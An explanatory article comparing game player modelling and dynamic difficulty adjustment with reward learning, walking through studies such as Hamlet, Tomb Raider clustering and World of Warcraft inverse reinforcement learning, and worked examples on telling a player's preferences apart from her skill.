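# What player modelling and dynamic difficulty adjustment reveal about inferring preferences from behaviour

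## What are player modelling and difficulty adjustment, and how do they resemble reward learning?

Player modelling means building a computed description of a person playing a game, usually from a record of how they play. This description, or player model, may cover skill, habits, feelings or preferences. Its best-known use is dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), in which software makes a game easier or harder during play according to how the player is doing. Game designers have written about DDA since the early 1980s. From the late 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers worked on a related problem called reward learning, which involves inferring the objective an AI system should pursue from people's actions or judgements. Both fields use recorded behaviour to infer facts about a person that a computer cannot record.

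### A game that hands out ammunition

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke and Chapman, 2004) describes Hamlet, a system then still in development that adjusts the difficulty of the first-person shooter *Half-Life*. When a player dies several times in a room with four enemies, for example, Hamlet leaves a health pack in the room, strengthens the player's ammunition or makes the enemies less accurate. If the player keeps struggling, it also puts more health and ammunition on the bodies of defeated enemies.

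They borrowed the method from inventory theory, the mathematics of keeping a warehouse stocked. Health is the stock and damage is the demand on it. The software records the damage in each tick of the game's clock and computes its mean μ and standard deviation σ. If hits are independent and equally likely throughout, total damage over the next t ticks roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. For a player with health h, the chance of running out is then

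P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((h − μt) / (σ√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To take invented numbers, suppose a player with 45 points of health has been losing 4 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Over ten seconds the expected loss is 40 points, give or take 19, and the chance of a shortfall is about 40%. When shortfalls keep recurring, Hunicke and Chapman speak of "flailing", and the system steps in.

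The calculations concern the player's health, but the decision to help assumes that someone who keeps dying would like to stop. That is often true, but a player who replays a fight on purpose, to win it with the weakest pistol, leaves much the same trace as a player who is stuck. Hunicke and Chapman took their aim from the psychological theory of flow, which holds that people enjoy a challenge that matches their skill, and they sketched two policies for applying it. One holds the player at about half health. The other, for more experienced players, keeps health at 15 or 20% most of the time. Nobody can tell from a log of damage which policy a given player would choose, and experience is a poor guide because an expert may want an easy evening. Hunicke and Chapman planned to attach heart-rate monitors to players and to count the system a success if it kept them equally aroused while keeping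 them alive longer, but this would not have established whether players liked the help.

### The vocabulary of the two fields

Developers can adjust more than difficulty. *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2011) introduced a framework in which a program uses a model of the player's experience to guide the levels or other content it creates. Matchmaking, the automatic choice of who plays with or against whom in an online game, needs some estimate of ability. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of TrueSkill, a rating system that infers ability from match results.

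In reward learning, the basic object is the reward function, which assigns a number to each action or situation, with higher numbers meaning better. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to collect as much reward as it can. This works well when the reward is a game score, but less well when nobody knows how to write the function down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how people choose. One common assumption, the Boltzmann model, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the action's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the person comes to pick the best action nearly every time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and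 colleagues, 2026) points out that IRL usually assumes the person is close to optimal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training large language models. Developers collect people's judgements, often as choices between two answers, and use them to train a reward model, whose score predicts how much people will prefer an outcome. They then train the AI system to score well on that model.

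The two literatures already overlap in places. *UBCL* (2025), a paper on artificial players with varied styles, cites work by Wang and colleagues that applied IRL to players of online role-playing games and found distinct reward structures in different groups.

### Four things that play can reflect

The player who dies four times in the same room may not aim well enough, or she may aim well but not have discovered the side door that leads behind the enemies. By the fourth attempt she may be tired and cross, and rushing. Or she may like charging in and not much mind dying. These explanations concern her skill, her knowledge of the game, her momentary feelings and her lasting preferences, and a health pack would help with only some of them.

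Skill is the easiest player trait to estimate, because games keep score. But a failure rate doesn't measure how hard a task feels to the player. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) separates objective difficulty, the probability that a player fails a specific task, from subjective difficulty, how hard the player finds it, which researchers can learn only by asking. According to the same paper, very few studies have examined how the two are related.

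A player can die from a lack of skill or a lack of knowledge, and the record looks the same either way. Hunicke and Chapman distinguish "overall skill" from "game-specific experience", but their shortfall formula cannot separate the two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the same difficulty formally, as the problem of observing someone who is still learning. Their example is a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers; a recommender that treats the early choices as taste will misjudge what the viewer likes. They first assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by taking the learner's latest choice to be the best one. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover *how much* better one option is than another. To recover that, they must also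 assume that the learner follows the Boltzmann model with a known β and that its estimates converge on the true rewards. Counting how often the learner picks each option is then enough.

Players' feelings change from minute to minute, and their behaviour is ambiguous evidence of them. Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues (2013) observe in *Player Modeling* that a player who barely touches the controls might be captivated and thinking, or bored and doing something else. Sensors do not remove the ambiguity, because the skin's electrical conductance rises with both excitement and frustration. A researcher also needs to know whether the player has just finished a level or just died.

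Reward learning mostly aims to infer lasting preferences, which are the furthest of the four quantities from the data. Cautious play in one session may predict more cautious play without reflecting a stable trait. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Green and co-workers in which features of behaviour predicted how well a player matched a set of artificial personas, but not the style that players ascribed to themselves. It is hard to say which description is more trustworthy, because people can be wrong about themselves too. Showing that a model is accurate about one of the four quantities therefore doesn't show that it is accurate about the other three, and researchers have to check each against its own kind of evidence.

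### The loop

*Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) describes how a developer builds a DDA system. The developer chooses a few variables, usually three to five, that track success and failure. In one *Pac-Man* study, these included how often the player bumped into walls. The software records the variables during play and divides the player's current performance by the performance expected at that point. With a margin of 0.2, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 requires no action, a lower ratio means the game is too hard, and a higher one means it is too easy. If the game is too hard or too easy, the software changes the enemies, supplies or events, preferably where the player will not notice.

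*AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), which reviews training systems, describes dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) as a control loop that measures a signal, compares it with a target and adjusts a parameter to close the gap. A thermostat works the same way. Reward learning also runs in a loop when developers keep collecting data from people who use or judge the trained system, and its steps correspond fairly well to those of DDA.

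| Step | In a game | In reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Observe behaviour | Deaths, supplies used, levels abandoned, answers to questions | Demonstrations of a task, or choices between two outputs |
| Estimate something hidden | Skill, knowledge, feeling or preference | A reward function or reward model |
| Change the system | Enemies, supplies, levels or opponents | The behaviour of the AI system |
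| New behaviour follows | The player responds to the altered game | People respond to the altered system, or judge its new outputs |

The last row shows the source of much of the trouble. Hunicke and Chapman remark that surplus ammunition encourages players to experiment and shoot first, while scarce health packs make them careful. So a system that gives ammunition to a struggling player may soon record aggressive play that it partly caused.

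The table does not show that DDA and IRL usually infer different things. In a typical DDA system, the designer decides that players want a challenge matched to their skill, and the software estimates that skill. IRL usually assumes competence and estimates the preference. Players' preferences still affect DDA through the choice of target. Sepulveda and colleagues think the best reference point comes from play-testers who said in a survey that they had fun, so each new player is measured against those play-testers' recorded performance.

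### From Crawford's advice to player data

Chris Crawford, who led the Games Research Group at the game maker Atari, advised designers in 1982 that a player's score should rise smoothly with practice. Ideally, the computer would recognise proficient play and introduce advanced features automatically, but he admitted that players more commonly had to state their own skill level. He thought it was hopeless, for the time being, to expect a microcomputer to assess a player's personality as well.

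Commercial games of the next two decades mostly followed that advice. *Crash Bandicoot* (1996) slowed obstacles and gave extra hit points to players who died often. Its lead designer said this was meant to help weaker players without changing the game for better ones. *Homeworld* (1999) set the size of the enemy fleet by the strength of the player's own. *Resident Evil 4* (2005) graded performance from 1 to 10 and adjusted the enemies to match, without most players knowing. *Left 4 Dead* (2008) used software to pace zombie attacks according to how the team was coping. Yannakakis and colleagues point out that this assumes players enjoy dramatic and unpredictable changes of pace. They grant that such assumptions hold for many players, since designers usually know their audience, but warn that the assumptions may exclude large groups who want something else.

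Academic work on player modelling had meanwhile become so varied that researchers needed a way to classify it. *An Inclusive Taxonomy of Player Modeling* (Smith, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) traces the term itself to a 2003 article by Houlette, whose models counted things like the smoke grenades a player threw. It dates the older practice of modelling an opponent's next move to 1950. The taxonomy classifies a model by whom it covers, what it is for, whether it concerns actions in the game or the player's reactions, and where it comes from. This gives 64 kinds, including a designer's private hunch about the audience. Two years later, Yannakakis and colleagues used a narrower definition that included only models based on human data or on tested theories. They also distinguished models that start from a psychological theory, which tend to miss features nobody thought of, from models that start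 from data, which pick up meaningless correlations.

*Tomb Raider: Underworld* sent data to its developer whenever a player finished a level, producing records of millions of play sessions. Researchers grouped the players by behaviour and found four types, including "pacifists", who played in a way the designers had not foreseen. But as Togelius, Shaker and Yannakakis (2018) point out in *Active Player Modelling*, the records did not include what players felt. Researchers have since begun using language models to write player profiles from play records. Validation has not kept pace, and a 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still lists validated player modelling among the less established parts of the field.

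### Games as a test bed, and the limits of the likeness

Games offer conditions for studying preferences that researchers rarely get elsewhere. Players make many small, low-stakes choices, the software can log each one, and the experimenter can change one thing while holding the rest fixed. The log can also include the options a player turned down. *Beyond Asking* (Lu, Yuan and Wang, 2026) relies on this, using a scrolling shooter whose engine lists the available options at every decision. A player who finishes a level without picking up a bonus may be indifferent to bonuses or may never have had one within reach, and only a record of the options can distinguish the two.

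They also built artificial players with known traits, such as a fixed willingness to pursue items, so that they could compare an inferred profile with the true one. They included a trait in the test only if varying it across six settings, with five runs each, steadily shifted its own behavioural measure and did not affect the measures of other traits. Few studies of human preference have known traits to check their inferences against. But bots are simpler than people, and the trial with human players had 12 participants.

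Evidence about players' experience can also be hard to obtain even when their choices are easy to record, because collecting it takes players' attention. Togelius and colleagues recall that finding a few hundred people to play a research version of *Super Mario Bros* and answer questions about it took considerable effort and much use of their own social networks.

The comparison with reward learning is weaker in other respects. A wrong guess about a player usually just makes the game dull, whereas an AI system trained on a wrong objective may act on it in medicine or finance. Low stakes also affect the evidence, because people take risks with a spare life that they would never take with their savings. Games set goals for their players, so someone who collects every coin may only be doing what the rules reward. Players also choose to play, and those who dislike a game mostly stop, so their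 preferences are largely missing from the data.

RLHF also has a wider reach than Hamlet. Hamlet could make a few kinds of adjustment for the same person whose play it had measured. RLHF typically pools judgements from one group of people to train a system that answers many others, including on subjects the judges never saw.

How people behave in a game may not show what they are like outside it. Yannakakis and colleagues report that van Lankveld and co-workers tried to infer players' personalities from their play, with some success, but noticed that an introvert may well play the way one would expect an extrovert to. A model could therefore predict a player's every move in the game and still mislead anyone who used it to make decisions for her outside the game.

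## How does a game estimate what a player likes from how they play?

A play log records actions and times. Researchers have to make an assumption to infer from it what a player likes, and the six methods in the table differ mostly in which assumption they make.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player types from theory | Questionnaire answers, or actions that a researcher has matched to motives | A type, or a score for each motive | The theory covers the motives that matter |
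| Clustering | Play logs | Groups of players with similar logs | People who play alike are alike |
| Supervised prediction | Logs, plus survey answers from the same players | A predicted survey answer | The survey measures the right thing |
| Training on known preferences | Logs of computer-controlled players, plus their coded preferences | A value for each preference | A preference shows in the same way in everyone's play |
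| IRL | Logs, plus a list of possible rewards | A weight for each reward | Players choose well, given what they want |
| Use as a vote | Records of how much players use each item | New items resembling the popular ones | People use what they like |

### Player types

In 1996 Richard Bartle, co-writer of the first multi-user dungeon (a text-based online world), divided the players of such games into achievers, explorers, socialisers and killers. He based the scheme on a long discussion among experienced players about what they wanted, so it originally described one audience for one kind of game. Later researchers used questionnaires and replaced the categories with scores, so that one person could score high on several motives at once. Nick Yee surveyed about 30,000 players of online role-playing games and identified ten motives in three groups. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng,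 2018) lists them as advancement, mechanics and competition (achievement); socialising, relationship and teamwork (social); and discovery, role playing, customisation and escapism (immersion).

The games company Ubisoft has its own survey, the Ubisoft Perceived Experience Questionnaire. Most of its 24 items are based on self-determination theory, which holds that people pursue an activity for its own sake when it gives them a sense of competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others). Three further items cover presence, the feeling of being inside the game's world. *Your Gameplay Says It All* (Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier work had shown that the scores predict how long people play, how much they spend and how long they play in groups.

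A log records what players do, so someone has to decide which actions count as evidence of which motive. Wang and colleagues did this for the online role-playing game *World of Warcraft*. They measured advancement by how fast a player gained levels compared with the average, and competition by visits to areas where players fight each other. The relationship score rose with the time a player had spent in their current guild, a standing club of players. They measured teamwork by the number of recent visits to zones with team features, and escapism by combining the length of the latest session with the number of days in a row the player had logged in.

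These guesses are reasonable, but they can be wrong. Long sessions on consecutive days may indicate escapism, but a student with a free week might play the same way. The researchers also kept only five of Yee's ten motives, the ones they could observe often in their data. They dropped discovery and role playing, so a player who plays mainly to explore would get a profile made up of the five motives they kept.

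### Clustering

With clustering, researchers group players by their logged behaviour first and interpret the groups afterwards. Drachen, Canossa and Yannakakis (2009) used this method in *Player Modeling using Self-Organization in Tomb Raider*, the study that found the "pacifists" among players of *Tomb Raider: Underworld*. The game is mostly jumping, climbing and solving puzzles, with some fighting. From the records of 25,240 players from November 2008, the researchers selected the 1,365 who had finished the game. They described each player with six numbers: total deaths, the shares of deaths caused by opponents, by falls and by hazards such as fire or traps, the time taken, and the number of requests for help with puzzles. The fastest player finished in under three hours and the slowest in nearly 29, and deaths ranged from 16 to 458.

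Drachen and colleagues then trained a self-organising map, a grid of 5,000 points that each hold six numbers, random at first. For each player, the algorithm finds the point whose numbers are closest to the player's, then shifts the numbers of that point and its neighbours towards them. After 100 rounds, players with similar records lie near each other on the grid, and ridges appear between groups. They inspected the map, marked off four groups and named them. The 122 Veterans rarely died and finished fast. The 270 Solvers were slow, often fell to their deaths and rarely asked for help. The 245 Runners were fast but died often, and the 641 Pacifists died mainly at the hands of opponents. Another 87 players lay on the borders between groups and got no label.

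The group names go beyond what the researchers measured. "Pacifist" suggests someone who would rather not fight, but none of the six numbers records whether a player avoided fights. These people may have disliked combat or simply been bad at it. The paper describes them as responding badly to moving or unexpected threats, which is about skill. The number of groups was also partly a judgement, since one of the simpler methods the researchers tried first gave three, four or five groups depending on the cutoff they chose. The researchers also chose which six numbers to use. They planned to add weapon use and movement through the levels, and a map trained on those might well divide the same players differently.

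About 95% of the recorded players are missing from the map because they had not finished the game. Some were probably still playing, but others had presumably given up, and a developer would most want to hear from that second group to find out what people dislike.

The method works well enough for its stated purpose of showing designers whether people play as intended. A designer who learns that nearly half of the players who finish the game die mainly in fights can act on that without knowing whether those players enjoy fighting.

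### Predicting what players say

A supervised model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Sometimes the game's logs already contain that answer. Togelius and colleagues describe how Mahlmann and co-workers trained decision trees on *Tomb Raider: Underworld* logs to predict at what stage a player would give up or, for those who finished, how long they would take. But if the model is meant to predict a feeling or a motive, the answer has to come from outside the game.

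Melhart and colleagues used Ubisoft's questionnaire to measure what players liked. They studied *Tom Clancy's The Division*, an online shooter in which players complete missions together and can also attack each other in one part of the map. The researchers had gameplay logs from 2016 to 2018 and the same players' questionnaire answers from 2018. They kept 298 of the 443 players after removing outliers and records with missing or corrupted entries. They described each player by 26 summary measures, such as days played, time in groups, missions completed and quality of equipment, and by four play styles identified in an earlier cluster analysis.

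The model compares two players and predicts which of them reported more competence, say, or more autonomy, rather than predicting either player's score. If player A scored higher than player B, the researchers subtracted B's 30 numbers from A's and labelled the result +1, then subtracted A's from B's and labelled that −1. They left out pairs whose scores differed by less than a tenth. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. They used nine tenths of the players for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times with a different tenth for testing each time.

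Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from the four play styles alone were right 57% of the time, which is weak support for the idea that clusters of behaviour capture what motivates people. Predictions from the 26 totals were much better, with 74% accuracy for a model limited to a straight boundary and 79% for one that allowed a curved boundary. Adding the play styles to the curved model raised its accuracy to just under 80%.

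The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92 to 94% on unseen players, but this comes from the best of the ten tests for each factor. Each test involved only about 30 players, so the best result may depend heavily on which players were in it. The 80% average is more representative, and it is a solid result for such coarse data, though the roughly 40,000 to 56,000 training pairs all come from comparing the same 298 people with one another.

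Even perfect predictions of the questionnaire answers would not establish what players prefer, because the questionnaire asks what the game made them feel. Someone who cares a lot about company may report little relatedness if the game has given her none. The players whom the model ranked highest for competence had mostly played more and progressed steadily, while many of those ranked lowest had rushed to the maximum level. It is unclear from the logs whether long play makes people feel capable or people who feel capable keep playing. The study surveyed each player once and used totals covering up to two years, so it could not track how anyone's motivation changed.

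Comparing different players' answers adds a further problem, since a cautious player's "4" may express a stronger feeling than an effusive player's "5". Melhart and colleagues say their method eliminates reporting bias, but they concede that averaging the questionnaire items lets some of it in. Asking the same player to compare two levels avoids the problem, because both judgements come from one person.

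### Players whose preferences are on file

A model that predicts survey answers may repeat any errors in them. Computer-controlled players, which Lu and colleagues also used, avoid this problem because their preferences are in the code. In the strategy game *Civilization IV*, historical leaders run rival empires. Each leader has an aggression score from 1 to 5, and scores for interests such as culture, gold, military power and science. Most of the interest scores are 0, and the exceptions are either a single 10 or a 5 and a 2. In *Player Modeling in Civilization IV*, Spronck and den Teuling (2010) tried to recover seven of these scores from the state of a game in progress.

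They had six leaders each play the other five, eight times each, in duels on a small map. After every turn they recorded 25 facts that a human player could also look up, including the number of cities, wealth and military power. They also recorded more than 100 comparisons with the opponent or with earlier turns. Because all leaders play much alike in the first 100 turns, they discarded those turns from every game. That left almost 55,000 observations, which they used to train a classifier for each preference. To count as useful, a classifier had to be right more often than always guessing the most common value, a guess that was right 66% of the time for culture.

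In new games between the same six leaders, the classifiers clearly beat the lazy rule on five of the seven preferences and did slightly better on the other two, growth and science. When Spronck and den Teuling tested the classifiers on six leaders who had not been in the training games, they did worse than the lazy rule on all seven preferences.

To find out why, the researchers trained another classifier to recognise the six original leaders and ran it on the new ones. It mostly misidentified Washington as Mansa Musa. Both play peacefully and build up their economies, but their coded preferences have little in common. Mansa Musa's interests are gold and religion. Washington's are military power and growth, the same as those of Cyrus, another new leader, who differs from him by a single point of aggression. Yet Cyrus's play looked more like Napoleon's. The leaders' style of play comes mostly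 from special-purpose code and only partly from the preference numbers, so the researchers could not infer the preferences from play, even though they already knew them.

Poor results can also hide a preference. Tokugawa was the only one of the original six with a strong interest in science, but he tends to do badly at it because he refuses to make deals with other players. According to Spronck and den Teuling, he needs his high preference value for science just to avoid falling far behind. A model that inferred an interest in science from scientific success would wrongly conclude that he has little.

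The researchers also tested the classifiers on two people. For a novice, the classifiers were less accurate than the lazy rule on every preference. For an experienced player, they were right 92% of the time on culture, against 51% for the lazy rule, and 81% on gold, against 56%. These results are better than those for the new leaders, but the researchers had asked the experienced player to stick to one focus throughout, as a computer-controlled leader would. They had also inferred the "true" values from the player's written comments. People who change their minds partway through a game are harder to model, and they are probably more common than people who keep one focus.

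Spronck and den Teuling concluded that a model of play styles might carry over to new players better than a model of exact preference values. They may be right, but modelling styles would give up part of the original aim, because Washington and Cyrus have the same interests but different styles.

### Working back from choices

The methods described so far learn how play relates to a label. IRL has no labels and relies instead on an assumption about how players choose, which here is that they pick whatever is worth most to them. Wang and colleagues applied IRL to a public dataset from one *World of Warcraft* server, which recorded the locations of more than 70,000 players every ten minutes over three years. They defined an action as staying in a zone or moving to another.

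They assumed that a player's total reward is a weighted sum of the five motives they had defined:

r = φ₁f₁ + φ₂f₂ + … + φ₅f₅,

where each f is the amount of one motive satisfied at that moment and the weights φ are non-negative and add up to 1. The task is to find the weights. First, for each motive separately, they estimated from the logs how much of it a player could expect in the long run after each possible move. Then they looked for weights under which the moves that players actually made come out best.

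Suppose a dungeon would give a player 1 unit of advancement and 4 of teamwork, while a solo quest would give 3 of advancement and no teamwork (these values are made up). If she picks the dungeon, her weights on advancement (φ_A) and teamwork (φ_T) must satisfy φ_A + 4φ_T ≥ 3φ_A, so her weight on teamwork is at least half her weight on advancement. Every recorded choice adds constraints of this kind. No set of weights will satisfy them all, because people make mistakes and sometimes wander, so the method picks the weights that minimise the total amount by which the constraints fail.

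Across all players, the weights were 40% advancement, 21% relationship, 16% teamwork, 12% escapism and 10% competition. They differed between groups. Warriors, for example, put more weight on advancement, and priests, whose spells mostly help others, put more on relationship. Guild members put more weight on relationship and teamwork than other players did, which the researchers saw as consistent with earlier studies of the game. But they had measured relationship by time spent in a guild, so players without one could hardly have scored well on it, and the finding is at least partly true by definition.

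As a test, the researchers used the weights to predict each player's next move, with options ranging from a few zones to more than a hundred. The predictions were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 31% for a classifier trained only to imitate the players. The comparison did not include the simplest guess, that the player stays put.

An analysis of the errors showed that the method could not separate what players wanted from how well they played. Some players spent hundreds of hours on quests alone and hardly rose in level. They may have enjoyed the quests, or they may not have known a faster way to advance. Because the method assumes players are competent, it necessarily treats slow progress as a lack of interest in progress.

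Wang, Sun and Zheng (2019) weakened the assumption in a later version of *Beyond Winning and Losing*. A choice now counts as reasonable unless an alternative would have served some motives better and none worse. The new version predicted 85.5% of moves, but this is not directly comparable with the earlier 56.5%, because a prediction now counted as correct if the player made the move at any point within five time steps. Under the same rule, the best of three older IRL methods scored 59.2%, so the improvement over those methods is still large.

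Wang and colleagues say that the weaker assumption largely eases the confusion between intention and poor play. It stops the model from treating some sensible choices as errors, but it does so by counting more behaviour as reasonable, and a lost player will sometimes do something that suits one of the five motives by accident. Wang and colleagues also warn that if one of the hand-written motive measures is inaccurate, the new method tends to make larger errors than competing methods, because it cannot reduce that motive's weight.

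### Firing as a vote

Both versions of the *World of Warcraft* study depend on somebody's list of motives. The space shooter *Galactic Arms Race* used no such list. Hastings, Guha and Stanley built it to breed new weapons from the ones that players used, as they describe in *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game* (2009). They thought that constantly asking people what they liked would spoil the game, so they treated firing a weapon as a vote for it.

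A weapon in this game is a small neural network that sets each particle's speed, direction and colour from its position. Every evolved weapon fires the same number of particles at the same strength, and only the pattern varies. A ship has three slots, so a player who picks up a fourth weapon has to drop one. While she fires a weapon, its score rises at a constant rate and the scores of the other two fall at the same rate, within limits of 1 and 1,000. The falling scores keep weapons that need a lot of firing from taking over, and the upper limit stops long-standing players from having more influence than newcomers.

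When a player destroys an enemy base, a new weapon appears. Four times in five, it is a slightly altered copy of an existing weapon, its parent, which the software picks at random with odds proportional to the weapons' scores. Half of the rest come from a stock that the developers evolved beforehand, and half are generated at random. If a lone player's three evolved weapons score 600, 300 and 100, the first will be the parent of 48% of new weapons and the last of 8%. In the online game, any weapon that any player holds can become a parent.

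In about two months, 1,007 accounts on one public server came across 379,081 weapons and picked up 35% of them. Some of the weapons were new to the developers, such as a gun that builds a wall of particles in front of the ship to block enemy fire. The straight-firing guns that everyone starts with made up only 4% of the weapons held by players above level 50, although the game paid them to trade an evolved weapon for a starter one. Hastings and colleagues infer that players preferred the evolved weapons.

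Players probably did like the weapons they used most, in the sense that they would rather have had them than not. But people in a shooting game use what keeps them alive, so a dull gun that wins fights will score well even with players who would enjoy something else. Hastings and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that the most-used weapons were probably either effective or worth keeping for their novelty. The scoring also penalises weapons that players value but seldom use, because a spectacular weapon saved for special occasions loses points whenever its owner fires another. The researchers left a comparison of players with evolved weapons and players with a fixed set to later work. It would have shown more about how much players valued the variety.

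The scheme has an advantage over methods that fit a single model to everybody, because it breeds popular weapons separately and never averages one group's taste with another's. Several kinds of weapon can therefore be popular on the same server.

### Predicting play and knowing tastes

Spronck and den Teuling distinguish an action model, which stores what a player is likely to do in a given situation, from a preference model, which should explain the player's actions and apply to unrecorded situations too. An action model can predict well without containing any preferences. If a player always turns left at the first junction, a count of her left turns will predict the next one but won't explain why she makes it.

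Accuracy also doesn't sharply distinguish between rival accounts of a player's motives. When Wang and colleagues put all the weight on advancement and none on the other four motives, they still predicted 45.9% of moves, against 56.5% with the fitted weights. Small random changes to the fitted weights lowered accuracy by four points. So the logs contain some information about motives, but accuracy differs by about ten points between assuming that a player cares only about levels and assuming that she cares mostly about other things. In some cases, rival reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so more of the same data will not help tell them apart.

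A wrong account of what players like can do little harm until the game changes. In November 2008 an expansion of *World of Warcraft* raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the estimated weight on advancement rose sharply. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new levels changed players' motivation. But players who had already reached level 70 may have liked levelling all along and been unable to show it in their play, because they had no levels left to gain. If so, the weights measured a mixture of what people wanted and what the game allowed, and anyone who had used the October figures to plan the expansion would have underestimated the demand for new levels. All commercial logs have this weakness because, as Togelius and colleagues point out, they cover only the versions of a game that people played.

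Other players complicate the inference further. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that people's actions directly reflect their personal rewards, since the same behaviour can come from different desires. A priest who heals a teammate may care about him, or may need him alive to win the fight. The two motives lead to different actions only when healing him no longer helps her, and a gameplay log may contain few such moments.

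Language models have made it easy to produce an account of a player's motives. Luo and colleagues' survey describes profiles that these models write from play records. Writing such a profile involves the same step as naming the *Tomb Raider* clusters, which is attributing a motive to a pattern of play. A profile of a cautious player who loves to explore may be based on the log or on a common story about people who play that way, and a reader can't tell which from the text. A developer could at least check whether the profile predicts what the player does when the game offers a choice that isn't in the log.

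## Can a game tell what players like from what they are able to do?

A player who avoids part of a game may dislike it or may be bad at it, and more records of the same behaviour need not settle which. An invented example shows why. A level has an easy route and a hard route that lead to different treasures. A player who fails gets nothing, so a route is worth the value she puts on its treasure multiplied by her chance of reaching it. She follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, which for two options becomes

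P(easy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the expected value of the easy route minus that of the hard one.

Player A values the hard route's treasure at 10 and the easy route's at 5. She succeeds 30% of the time on the hard route and 90% on the easy one, so the routes are worth 3 and 4.5 to her. Player B values the treasures at 5 and 6.67 and succeeds 90% of the time on both routes, so they are worth 4.5 and 6 to him. For both players the easy route is worth 1.5 more (d = 1.5), and they take it 82% of the time. A much prefers the hard route's treasure but usually fails to get it, whereas B prefers the easy route's treasure and can usually get either. Their choices alone would not reveal this difference, even after a thousand visits.

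Suppose the developer makes the hard route easier, so that A succeeds there 90% of the time. The route is now worth 9 to her, d falls to −4.5, and she takes the easy route about once in a hundred visits. B already succeeded 90% of the time, so his choices don't change. Even if the change made him certain to succeed, he would still take the easy route 73% of the time. A few visits are enough to tell them apart, because A is now about 160 times as likely as B to take the hard route three times in a row. The developer can therefore change the difficulty as an experiment to find out whether a player avoids a route because of inability or dislike.

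### What the experiment takes for granted

Two more players make the experiment harder to interpret. C is as unskilled as A but cares little for either treasure. D has A's tastes and B's skill but wrongly expects to fail on the hard route.

| Player | Value of hard and easy treasure | Chance of success on hard and easy route | Takes easy route at first | Takes easy route after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
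| A | 10 and 5 | 30% and 90% | 82% | 1% |
| B | 5 and 6.67 | 90% and 90% | 82% | 82% |
| C | 1 and 2 | 30% and 90% | 82% | 71% |
| D | 10 and 5 | 90% and 90%, but believes 30% and 90% | 82% | 82% |

A and C have the same skill and at first make the same choices, so even a developer who knew their success rates exactly could not tell which treasure either preferred. The first level gives one equation with two unknowns, 0.9*e* − 0.3*h* = 1.5, where *e* is the value of the easy treasure and *h* that of the hard one. The altered level gives a second equation, which for A is 0.9*e* − 0.9*h* = −4.5. Subtracting it from the first leaves 0.6*h* = 6, so *h* is 10 and *e* is 5. For B the second equation is the same as the first, because his odds did not change. To learn his values, the developer would have to change something that affects him, for instance halving his chance of success on the easy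 route.

D is harder to distinguish from B because their choices, success rates and responses to the change all match. Yet D would rather have the hard treasure, and avoids that route only because she misjudges her chances. If the developer told her the true odds, she would switch to the hard route and B would not. She might also find out for herself, since she tries the hard route on about 18 visits in a hundred and wins 16 of them. But designers of DDA usually prefer players not to notice an adjustment, and a player who hasn't noticed one has no reason to change her route. A hidden change therefore has to last long enough for players to discover their new odds before their choices can be used to infer their preferences.

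Ordinary DDA also makes its changes at the wrong moments for an experiment. Hamlet, the *Half-Life* system, helps players after they have been failing. If a player then starts taking the hard route, the cause may be the help or the practice she has just had. For players who are still learning, like those Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, the chances of success change from one visit to the next even without help. Making some of the changes at random would separate the effect of help from that of practice, though it would sometimes help people who don't need it. Randomising would not work for players who want the hard treasure because it is hard to get, since an easier route would change how much they value the treasure as well as their chances of getting it.

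*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL together with a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. It cites a result from Cao and colleagues (2021) that generalises the two-equation calculation. They proved that watching someone in two environments can identify her rewards up to an added constant, if the environments differ enough in their transition laws (the probabilities with which each action leads to each outcome). In the two-route example, the assumption that failure is worth nothing fixes the constant.

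### Many rewards for one behaviour

Without such a second environment, very many explanations are possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which introduced IRL, begins by describing every reward function under which a given policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, is optimal. The result assumes that the person makes no mistakes and that the reward depends only on the situation she is in. As Martin points out in a university lecture on IRL, these reward functions always include one that gives the same reward everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything.

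People reveal more about their preferences when they sometimes choose the worse option. If A never made mistakes, she would always take the easy route, and an observer would learn only that it was worth more to her than the hard one. Her occasional mistakes show how much more. Even so, Rawat and Rust give a formula that produces a perfectly fitting reward for anyone by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For all four players in the table, this gives −0.2 for the easy route and −1.7 for the hard one. The difference is 1.5, as it should be, but these rewards are only another way of expressing how often the player took each route.

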